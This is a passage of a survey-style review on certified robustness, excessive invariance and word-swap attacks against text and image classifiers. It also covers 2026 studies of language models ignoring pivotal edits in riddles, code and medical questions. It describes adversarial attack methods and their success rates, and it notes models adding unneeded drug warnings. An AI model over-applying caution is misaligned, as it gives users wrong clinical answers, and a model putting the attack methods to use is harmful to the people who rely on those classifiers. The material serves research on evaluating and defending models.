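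The approximation separated safe changes such as blur and noise from unsafe ones, which measuring the largest change to any pixel could not do. However, the unsafe changes in this test replaced one photograph with an entirely different one from another class. The textual equivalent would be telling a typo from a completely different review, which is much easier than telling a typo from an inserted "not".

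### Why these regions carry over badly to text

If adaptive robustness were applied to text by counting changed words, the regions would be too small even with perfect knowledge of the labels. For the original sentence "The film was good", the largest safe ball contains only that sentence, because "The film was bad" is one word away. The ball excludes even "The movie was good". Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's region also excludes it, because it is as close to "The movie was bad" as it is to the original.

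With ordinary training data, the regions would be too large. Two 100-word reviews with opposite labels might differ in 80 positions, and a radius of half that distance would allow almost 40 changed words, enough to reverse a review. Adding close pairs to the data would help. Kaushik and colleagues (2019), whom Tramèr and colleagues cite, asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. But if every review had a counterpart one word away, the regions would again be too small to allow any changes. Adjusting the radius can't solve this problem, because the distance counts a change to "movie" the same as a change to "bad".

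Word vectors allow finer distances, but the sample size in Chowdhury and Urner's proof grows at least as fast as 3 to the power of the number of coordinates. For a single word vector of 300 numbers, that is more than 10^140 examples. Real data may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for vectors of this length.

The directional score of Muthukumar and colleagues looks more promising, since it could treat changing "film" to "movie" differently from changing "good" to "bad". But it relies on points partway between two inputs, and a point halfway between the vectors of two reviews usually corresponds to no text, so it has no correct label. One could instead score word swaps directly by how strongly they push a review towards the other label, but the resulting table would be a sentiment lexicon, which is already a simple classifier.

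Casadio and colleagues start from sentences instead. They convert a sentence and a set of its rewordings to vectors and enclose these in a box, rotated to fit more tightly. Such boxes were easier to verify than balls drawn around single sentences, and they captured more rewordings that hadn't been used to build them. This is the safe-subset approach applied to vectors, and it depends on the rewordings being safe, which isn't guaranteed. Their stray question about taking pleasure in a conversation, for example, came from a language model that was supposed to rephrase the original.

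## How can a classifier be provably robust and still wrong?

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives every text in a perturbation set the same label as the original text. If the classifier labels the original correctly, but the set contains a text with a different correct label, the classifier must mislabel that text. The classifier is then excessively invariant, and a better proof technique wouldn't help, because the proof is already correct.

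An invented review reads "The acting in this film is stunning". If a word list allows "amazing" or "shocking" in place of "stunning", and "movie" in place of "film", there are six possible texts, counting the original. A list built from word vectors could easily contain "shocking" as a substitute for "stunning", since both words express astonishment, but "shocking acting" means bad acting. The table compares a human reader's labels with the outputs of two classifiers.

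| Text | Human label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting in this film is stunning" (original) | positive | positive | positive |
| "The acting in this movie is stunning" | positive | positive | positive |
| "The acting in this film is amazing" | positive | positive | positive |
| "The acting in this movie is amazing" | positive | positive | positive |
| "The acting in this film is shocking" | negative | positive | negative |
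| "The acting in this movie is shocking" | negative | positive | negative |

Muthukumar and colleagues write that robust accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness". On this one review, classifier A has a certified accuracy of 100% because the measure compares all six outputs with the label of the original. By the human labels, A is right about only four of the six. B is right about all six, but its output changes within the set, so it cannot be certified and its certified accuracy is 0%.

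A larger test set might reveal the conflict. Suppose it also contains "The acting in this film is shocking", labelled negative, and the word lists work in both directions. Both reviews then have the same six texts as their perturbation set. No classifier can be constant on that set and right about both reviews, so certified accuracy can't exceed 50%. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that if the perturbation sets of all the data overlap to form one connected region, a classifier can avoid corrupted-instance errors only if every input has the same correct label. But a test set of a few thousand reviews will rarely contain two that are so close together, and without such a pair the score doesn't reveal the problem.

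A could be considered right if the goal is to recover the label the input had before someone damaged it. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the corrupted-instance definition suits such cases. If a vandal changed "stunning" to "shocking", "positive" is what the reviewer meant. However, the classifier receives only the altered text, and another reviewer could have written the same sentence and meant it.

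### From ignored evidence to robust mistakes

A classifier can be excessively invariant even if it has no certificate and wasn't trained for robustness. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with ordinary image classifiers. The researchers built a network that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can turn any such list back into an image. Only the first 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, determine the label. They took those 1,000 numbers from one image and the rest from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network that can't run backwards.

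They attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position identified the digit. A standard network trained on these images made no errors on the training set, but got 74% of test images wrong when the pixel was missing, because it had relied mostly on the pixel. Their own reversible network got 57% wrong, which fell to 35% when they also penalised any information about the label in the numbers that the classifier didn't use.

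The same mistake can count as excessive invariance or excessive sensitivity, depending on the starting point. Classifier A wrongly labels "The acting in this film is shocking" positive. Compared with the "stunning" original, this is excessive invariance, because the output should have changed and didn't. But if A correctly labels "The acting in this film is awful" negative, replacing "awful" with "shocking" changes the output when it shouldn't, which is excessive sensitivity. Testing for only one kind of error is still not enough. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that a constant classifier is never excessively sensitive from any starting point.

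In a second paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued that training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Most pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changing them by less than 0.5 usually has no effect, and the classifier is very robust. But someone can add grey strokes just below the threshold that turn a one into a four for any human reader, and the two images will be identical after rounding.

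### The altered digits

The same five researchers published an expanded version in 2020, with Tramèr as first author. They chose MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. Researchers considered robustness on MNIST nearly solved.

To alter a digit, Tramèr and colleagues searched the training images for a similar one with a different label, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, small shifts, shearing and resizing to improve the match. They then moved each pixel of the original towards the matched image, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. Another version of the attack let pixels change by any amount but tried to change as few as possible, about 26 of the 784 on average. They made 100 digits with each attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor,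 within the same limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a label other than the original. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label.

| Change to the image | Made by | Share of digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
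| Any pixel, by at most 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Any pixel, by at most 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Any pixel, by at most 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Any pixel, by at most 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The rates for the program may be slightly too high. For the few-pixel attack, Tramèr and colleagues count 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55 in the text, which brings the total to 100, but their table also has 55%. For the 0.3 attack, they give 14 digits in the text and 21% in the table. Presumably the lower counts use the 70% threshold and the higher ones include every digit whose most common answer changed.

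In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used an extension of interval bound propagation to train a network whose certified accuracy was 87% for pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made digits, it agreed with the human labels on 12%, where guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. The 63% and 12% equal the shares of digits that had not received a new human label (100% minus 37% and 100% minus 88%), as one would expect of a network that almost never changes its answer.

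It is less clear how much worse robust networks are than ordinary ones. On the digits altered by up to 0.4 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time and the robust ones between 8% and 27%. At 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33% of the time and the robust ones between 0% and 19%, but only 21 digits had a new label, and in the 2019 version the ordinary network also scored 0%. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks trained against increasingly large changes. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often about the altered digits. A network trained against changes of 0.2 had little of the intended protection at 0.3, where an attack cut its accuracy to 6%, but it was already more excessively invariant there than an ordinary network.

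Later work found label-flipping changes at a much smaller radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the standard radius of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, an attack fooled the network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those images, and 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, the network and most of the human raters gave the same supposedly wrong answer. Removing all 727 raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The raters were few and not independent, but the result suggests that scoring by the original label can also make a network look worse than it is, because it counts some answers as errors even when most people would give them too.

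### Why no radius is right

As the example of "The film was good" showed, a classifier is excessively invariant if its certified radius covers a change that flips the correct label, but with a smaller radius it can still be excessively sensitive to harmless changes outside that radius.

The two problems can overlap. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. The first change was almost imperceptible and had a size of 24.3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The second replaced the ball with a strawberry and had a size of 23.2. Any radius that covers the first change also covers the strawberry. A radius of 23 excludes the strawberry but gives no protection against the first change, and choosing a separate radius for each photograph wouldn't help. The lemma of Tramèr and colleagues implies that a distance measure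 that always ranked such changes correctly would already solve the task.

Chowdhury and Urner's objection to using the same radius everywhere applies here too. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs. Similarly, changing two words can reverse the sentiment of a one-line review but will rarely reverse that of a page of praise.

### Features that are too robust

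An excessively invariant classifier can do well on ordinary test data partly because the data has gaps. A classifier can keep its answer constant over a large region around every training example only if no example with a different label lies inside that region. The digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits.

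The classifier also needs a feature that predicts the label in the dataset and is hard to alter, but isn't what makes the label correct. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that the digit is an eight, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect that number. Among digits in general, it is presumably a very poor predictor of which digit someone wrote.

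They construct a small mathematical example, simplified here. Each input contains two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time in general, but 99% of the time in the dataset, because whoever collected it left out unusual cases. An adversary can change each number by up to 0.99, which is enough to flip the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that uses the first number follows the correct rule but has a certified accuracy of zero, while one that uses the second has a certified accuracy of 99%. Training for robustness to changes of this size therefore favours the second classifier, even though the adversary can make every one of its answers wrong by flipping the sign of the first number, and so the correct label, where necessary.

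Replacing words in a review never changes how many words it contains. If 90% of the long reviews in a collection were positive and 90% of the short ones negative, a classifier that only counted words would have a certified accuracy of 90% against every possible word replacement, including "awful" for "stunning".

If the people training a classifier know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues did this by randomly rotating and shifting digits. Their networks agreed with people more often about altered digits, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) took a more direct approach and trained on both kinds of error at once. This gave the best accuracy over a wide range of assumptions about how common each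 kind is. Training against only one kind left little or no robustness to the other. The label-flipping images all came from a single algorithm, so it is unclear whether the combined training protects against images made by other algorithms.

### The fault is in the proxy

A perturbation set that really preserved labels could not produce a provable error, because a classifier that gave every text in it the original's correct label would be right about all of them. The same is true of a set that really preserves meaning, provided that the task's label depends only on meaning. Formality labels don't, so meaning preservation is the wrong target for them. In the example of the stunning acting, "shocking" changes both the label and the meaning, so either target would exclude it. The perturbation set includes it only because the word list is a poor proxy for both.

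Gosch and colleagues checked this without human labellers by using artificial networks of linked items, where the task is to classify each item. Because they generated the networks themselves, they could calculate an item's most probable class before and after links were added or removed. For most items, the usual perturbation sets included many changes that altered this class. Every classifier they tested kept its answer beyond the point where it should have changed, and earlier work would have counted this as robustness. It made up a considerable part of the robustness that such work would have measured. They also proved, as a counterpart to the result of Suggala and colleagues, that the best possible classifier makes neither kind of error on an item newly added to the network.

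Even a perfect perturbation set would not rule out excessive invariance outside that set. If "shocking" were removed from the list, classifier A could be certified correct on the remaining four texts and still label "The acting in this film is wooden" as positive, because the certificate doesn't cover that sentence.

Recent work on certification still assumes the proxy is sound. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) assumes that the permitted changes are imperceptible, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies one fixed limit to every pixel of every image and calls this standard. For text, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toxicity classifier over every point within a fixed distance of an example's word vectors.

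### Does naming the label encourage loose proxies?

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies text classifiers against any insertion, deletion or replacement of words, up to some number of edits. On IMDB, the median certificate covers two edits, or more than 10^14 texts per review. Two arbitrary edits can't be assumed to preserve meaning, but the average IMDB review has 231 words and most pairs of edits don't change its sentiment, so the set seems a reasonable proxy for texts with the same label. Some edits do change the sentiment, though. Two are enough to add "Just kidding." to the end of a positive review, and Huang and colleagues note that a single word such as "not" can matter.

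When the proxy is a number of edits, researchers can measure success by the size of the certified set. Huang and colleagues compare methods partly by how many texts each certificate covers. The follow-up, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), reports that the median size grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a classifier that sorts news by topic, this may be progress, since a few edits seldom turn a sports report into business news. For a sentiment classifier, a larger set is more likely to contain texts whose true label has changed, and each of these adds as much to the total as a correctly handled paraphrase.

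A claim about labels is easier to refute than a claim about meaning. Tramèr and colleagues only had to ask people which digit they saw, and people agreed almost unanimously on the unaltered images. People would probably agree much less on whether "stunning" and "amazing" mean the same thing, and a defender of the word list could dispute any particular verdict. But certified accuracy can be computed without asking anyone about the altered texts, so defining the guarantee by labels exposes a loose proxy only if someone looks for changes that flip the label. A weak search can make the proxy look much safer than it is. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, a program flipped the human label of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor flipped 88%.

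## Does robustness training make language models ignore changes that matter?

The simplest way to make a classifier stable under word swaps is to give each group of interchangeable words one shared vector. The network then can't tell the words apart, so no swap can change its output and there is no need to calculate bounds. Jia and colleagues considered this approach for their own word lists. Each list holds only a word's close neighbours, but if neighbours share a vector, then neighbours of neighbours must share it too, and so on. Merging the lists this way put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, while 24,389 of the others had no neighbours. The large group included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier with this vocabulary would be robust to swaps but could not use those words to tell praise from complaint.

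### Chains of near-synonyms

The merging goes wrong because near-synonymy is not transitive. In the invented chain "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor", "bad", each word is close in meaning to the next, but the first and last are opposites.

Having the same label is transitive, since if O(x) = O(x′) and O(x′) = O(x″), then O(x) = O(x″). So if "The film was good" is positive and "The film was bad" is negative, the label must change at some single step of the chain, perhaps between "passable" and "mediocre". Readers may disagree about which step, but the majority label still has to change somewhere. The only exception is a chain that passes through a word that makes the sentence impossible to label.

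"Good" and "bad" ended up in the same group, so Jia and colleagues' lists must contain at least one link of this kind. Counter-fitting pushes the two words apart, but a chain of many short steps can still connect them.

Jia and colleagues forbid swapping the same word twice, so each certificate covers only one step in a chain of swaps. But training applies to many reviews at once. If the training set had a review for every word in the chain, their perturbation sets would overlap, and a network that was constant on each set would give "good" and "bad" the same label. A network trained on correct labels has to change its label somewhere along the chain, which makes it less stable or less accurate. Their best certified network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than an ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews. They suggest that the permitted swaps may act as noise,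 but also that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help, so the low figure doesn't prove that conflicts along the chain are the cause.

### Fewer synonym errors, more ignored antonyms

Researchers had noticed that models ignored meaningful changes before anyone connected the problem with robustness training. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems for both kinds of error. To find over-stability, their name for excessive invariance, they replaced words with antonyms or added negations. For example, a system is over-stable if it gives the same reply to "I can log in" and "I can't log in".

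Chen and colleagues asked in 2022 whether training against one kind of error makes the other worse. They trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa with the SAFER method of Ye and colleagues, which randomly replaces words with listed synonyms during training. After each of 15 passes through the data, they ran two attacks on examples the model classified correctly. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word, with one from the lexical database WordNet, and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

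They chose tasks in which an antonym is likely to change the correct label. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They left the "neither" pairs out of the antonym attack because an antonym might not change their label. For pairs of Quora questions, they attacked only the duplicates. For example, replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of two duplicate questions about analog and digital systems makes them non-duplicates.

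The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after ordinary training, SAFER training and A2T training. A2T searches for synonym swaps that fool the network and trains the network on them.

| Task and network | Synonym attack: ordinary | Synonym attack: A2T | Synonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: ordinary | Antonym attack: A2T | Antonym attack: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
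| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Quora, BERT | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

In all four cases, SAFER training made the synonym attack much less successful and the antonym attack more successful. The same happened to BERT on two further datasets, though on one of them the antonym attack's success rate rose only from 69.9% to 72.1%. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so the networks had not simply become worse at the task. Chen and colleagues also found that training on smaller batches of examples strengthened both effects, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose by chance in one training run.

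### How much the experiment supports

The antonym figures are not error rates, because nobody labelled the altered sentences. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some antonym swaps leave the correct label unchanged, so the network should keep its answer. Suppose 20 of 100 swaps are like this, and the ordinary network keeps its answer on 12 of them and the SAFER network on 18. If the two networks behave alike on the other 80, the antonym attack would succeed six points more often against the SAFER network, about the rise for BERT on MNLI, even though that network only made six fewer mistakes. This explanation is less plausible for the Quora duplicates, since an antonym in only one of the questions will usually make them different questions.

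The synonym lists are another weak point. Chen and colleagues built them from each word's nearest neighbours among standard GloVe vectors, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They didn't use counter-fitted vectors, so some of the "synonyms" may well have been antonyms. If so, the training directly taught the networks to ignore some of the changes that the antonym attack later made. The rise would still be real, but errors in the lists would have caused it, and training on clean lists might not have the same effect.

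The results for negation fit this explanation. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER training increased the share of these changes that the networks ignored on the Quora task but had no significant effect on MNLI. If the training had made the networks less sensitive to meaning in general, they should have ignored more negations on both tasks.

The A2T results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between errors on synonyms and errors on antonyms. A2T made the synonym attack less successful in every case, while the antonym figures barely changed on MNLI and fell by almost nine points for BERT on Quora. However, A2T protected against synonyms much less than SAFER did, so a trade-off might appear only under stronger training. Any trade-off also need not be permanent, since networks trained on both kinds of change ignored far fewer antonyms.

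This experiment provides little evidence about certificates, even though SAFER is a certification method. SAFER certifies only the vote over random rewordings, whereas Chen and colleagues attacked the network's ordinary predictions. Nobody checked whether the texts with the strongest certificates were also the ones on which the network ignored antonyms.

Robustness training accounted for only a minority of the ignored antonyms. On MNLI, normally trained networks already kept their answer in more than half of the attacks, and SAFER training raised that rate by 6 percentage points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. In a side experiment on toxic comments, attacks could almost always add toxic words without changing the classifier's prediction. Chen and colleagues left that task out because it offered no interesting trade-off to explore.

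### Robustness training for large language models

Some methods for training large language models have a similar aim to certification against lists of synonyms, though developers don't certify these models that way. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes consistency methods, which compare the model's output for a clean prompt x with its output for an altered prompt x′. In general form, the training loss is the ordinary loss plus λ·D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)), where p is the model's probability distribution over outputs, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if both prompts lead to the same distribution.

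The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer. It teaches the model to ignore the difference between x and x′ when x′ is a harmless rewording, but it also pulls the two outputs together when x′ is a different request, just as a "synonym" list containing antonyms would for a classifier. Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to remove an average shift that rewordings cause in the outputs of the network's modules, to which they trace much of the instability.

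Robustness training could therefore make large models ignore changes that matter. Showing that it does would require comparing the same model with and without such training. The larger tests of ignored edits described below use models as their developers released them, so they can show whether a model ignores an edit, but not whether robustness training is the cause.

### Altered programming problems

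In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed the wording of 50 programming problems from LeetCode step by step. In one condition, a language model replaced a single pivotal word, for example changing "max" to "min", up to ten times in succession. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the altered problems, and the researchers ran them against the original problems' tests. A program that still passes has presumably solved the old problem. About 46% passed, and the researchers count the other 54% as having adapted to the change.

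The 54% of programs that failed the old tests may include wrong programs as well as ones that solve the new problem, since the models already failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. If programs for those problems also failed the old tests after the edits, then 50% to 54% of the programs for the remaining problems still passed. The old tests can also miss programs that solve the new problem, because an altered problem can have the same answers as the original on those tests. The average also mixes prompts with one changed word and prompts with ten. For most of the models without extended reasoning, fewer than 30% of programs passed the old tests by the tenth change.

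Other conditions suggest that the models often recognised a familiar problem rather than working from its description. When Ismailov and Asanova deleted increasing amounts of the text but kept the function's descriptive name, about 85% of programs still passed. With a neutral name, the median fell to 65%. For pivotal words, the neutral name lowered the pass rate from 46% to 34%, although the step-by-step results show a gap of only 3 to 6 points. The name may also contradict the description, besides triggering a memory. If the description now asks for the smallest value and the function is still called something like "findLargest", the original program is a defensible answer.

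It is also sometimes unclear whether the model should adapt. One problem involved counting the segments in a text, with a segment defined as a run of "non-space characters", and an edit changed "characters" to "phonemes". All six models still split the text at spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt, but the number of runs between spaces is the same whatever their contents are called. Anyone measuring ignored changes first has to establish that the correct answer has changed, and perturbation sets have the same problem.

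### The failure in newer models

Studies from 2026 pair each question with an altered version whose correct answer is known. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. The answer to "What do you call a fly without wings?" is "a walk", but the altered version asks about a fly with wings, and the answer is "a fly". Nine models averaged 84.9% correct on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%, so the altered riddles were not especially hard.

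On the altered riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.1%, GPT-5.4 43.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. All three answered without extended reasoning, which may have made the failure more common. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst when well-known probability puzzles were disguised or altered. In its version of the Monty Hall problem, the contestant should stay with the original door, but several models still gave the famous answer, which is to switch. But Ismailov and Asanova found that reasoning versions of models adapted no better than ordinary ones.

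The failure also appears outside famous puzzles, in medical questions. For *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from published prescribing rules and had experts check them. In 89 pairs of questions, a change in a patient's details alters the correct answer. For example, one rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults if a measure of kidney function is below 30, so it doesn't apply to a patient with a value of 52.

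On average, the 28 models answered both questions correctly in 20.0% of pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. Scoring requires the exact set of correct options, so some of the failures are partly right answers. The models were right more often when a patient's details made a warning apply (57.7%) than when the details meant that it didn't (37.1%). When the warning didn't apply, 85.6% of the wrong responses mentioned the changed detail, but 69.8% chose the same drugs as before. One model correctly determined that the tramadol rule didn't apply to the patient with the value of 52, but still recommended a lower dose.

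*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' diagnoses on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. To make the second description in each pair, a language model replaced the findings that pointed to one disease with findings that pointed to its closest rival, and left the rest alone. Physicians judged 96.1% of 1,500 sampled pairs valid. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but repeated the original diagnosis in 51.9% of those cases after the findings changed. The corresponding repeat rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

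The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so a model that picked between them at random would repeat the old diagnosis half the time and give the correct new one half the time. GPT-5 gave the correct new diagnosis in only 29% of the cases it had first solved. It therefore leans towards the old diagnosis, though less than the 51.9% suggests on its own.

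Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro far outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on both the altered riddles (91.1% against 48.3%) and the drug pairs (48.3% against 20.2%). But GPT-5.2 solved fewer drug pairs than GPT-5 (29.2% against 38.2%), and GPT-5.4 did no better on the altered riddles than GPT-4.1. Most of these models now have successors, but the results show that the failure lasted well into 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores suggest that the failure isn't a fixed limit of language models.

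### Memorised problems and familiar associations

Fascendini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that memorised problems are one cause. They gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the original and 24% lower on the altered version. Stability training would not obviously produce that pattern, since there is no reason for it to affect memorised riddles more than others.

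Memorising a riddle doesn't always stop a model from recognising an altered version, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but their scores on the altered riddles were 61 points apart.

Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the results on the medical pairs, because Hou and colleagues wrote new ones. The results suggest instead that models learn to associate a drug with its dangers, and that this association persists when the condition for the warning is missing. Additional medical training helped but didn't remove the imbalance. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical version of Gemma 3, solved 23.6% of the pairs, compared with 5.6% for the general version. But it was right 76.1% of the time when a warning applied and only 32.4% when one didn't. A general preference for caution could add to the effect, since an unnecessary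 warning may seem safer than a missing one.

A single strong cue can also outweigh the rest of a question. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred walking, though the car has to be there to get washed. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and inconsistent effects. Going to a car wash rather than a coffee shop still shifted the models' preference towards driving at every distance, but usually not by enough to change the answer at 100 metres.

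People make some of these mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that one-word changes to everyday questions about cause and effect produced similar errors in people and in 46 language models. This shows that robustness training isn't the only possible cause of ignored edits, though it doesn't excuse a model that misses a relevant detail in a medical record.

The kinds of model that ignore changes that matter also lose accuracy after harmless ones, which suggests that too much stability is not the main cause. In *Brittlebench* (2026), altering individual words or adding surrounding text reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by amounts comparable to the losses of open-weight models. Paraphrases written by a language model reduced accuracy less.

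Researchers can test both kinds of edit on the same problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes mathematics problems that a model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, then changes one number in each, usually by 1 or 2, and separately paraphrases each problem without changing its meaning. A model that relies on a memorised answer may repeat it after the number changes, whereas one that calculates should reach a new answer. To isolate the effect of robustness training, researchers could test both edits on two copies of a model, only one of them trained with a consistency penalty, using newly written problems that neither copy could have memorised. If the copy trained with the penalty repeated the old answer more often after a number changed, the training would be responsible.

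## Do people agree about which rewordings keep the label or the meaning?

People have to judge whether an edit should change a classifier's answer, because annotators stand in for the labelling oracle and readers are the final judges of whether two texts mean the same thing. To check the label, researchers show someone only the altered text, ask which label fits, and compare the answer with the original's label. To check the meaning, they show both texts side by side and ask whether they mean the same thing.

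### Nine attacks judged for label and meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about both labels and meaning. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. The survey used more than 3,000 texts of at most 50 words, including originals and altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Each participant labelled five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, in mixed order, as positive or negative. Later, each saw four other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes").

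Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of altered reviews in a different class from the original. That overstates the effect of the alterations, because participants also gave an unexpected label to 11% of the original reviews. If the alterations were as likely to switch an unexpected answer as an expected one, they switched about 22% of answers.

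| Attack | Expected label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 2.11 |

For BAE and CLARE, the labels were not much better than chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a later attack that finds replacements in a similar way. Human reviewers judged that 7% of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical.

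Across the nine attacks, those that kept more labels generally kept more meaning too, with a correlation of about 0.87 between the two columns. But some attacks did well on labels and badly on meaning. The labels for IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA were not significantly worse than those for unaltered reviews, yet all four attacks averaged below 3 ("almost") for meaning. Kuleshov is the clearest case, with 86.8% expected labels and a meaning rating of only 2.09.

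Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered text valid if people perceive the same "semantic properties of interest" in it as in the original. They add in a footnote that for classification these properties "boil down to the class labels". By that definition, the Kuleshov attack produces valid texts about as reliably as any of the nine attacks, although participants thought its texts only "somehow" kept their meaning. This is a reasonable definition of label preservation, but its wording makes a claim about labels sound like a claim about meaning.

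The FGA result matters most for certification, because FGA is the faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its meaning rating was the highest of the nine attacks but still below "almost". Swaps of this kind therefore look closer to label-preserving, as Jia and colleagues called them, than to meaning-preserving. The evidence for labels is limited, though, because the survey collected only about 210 label answers per attack, too few to rule out a real drop of a few points. The altered texts had also all fooled a classifier, so the percentages don't carry over to a random sample from a perturbation set.

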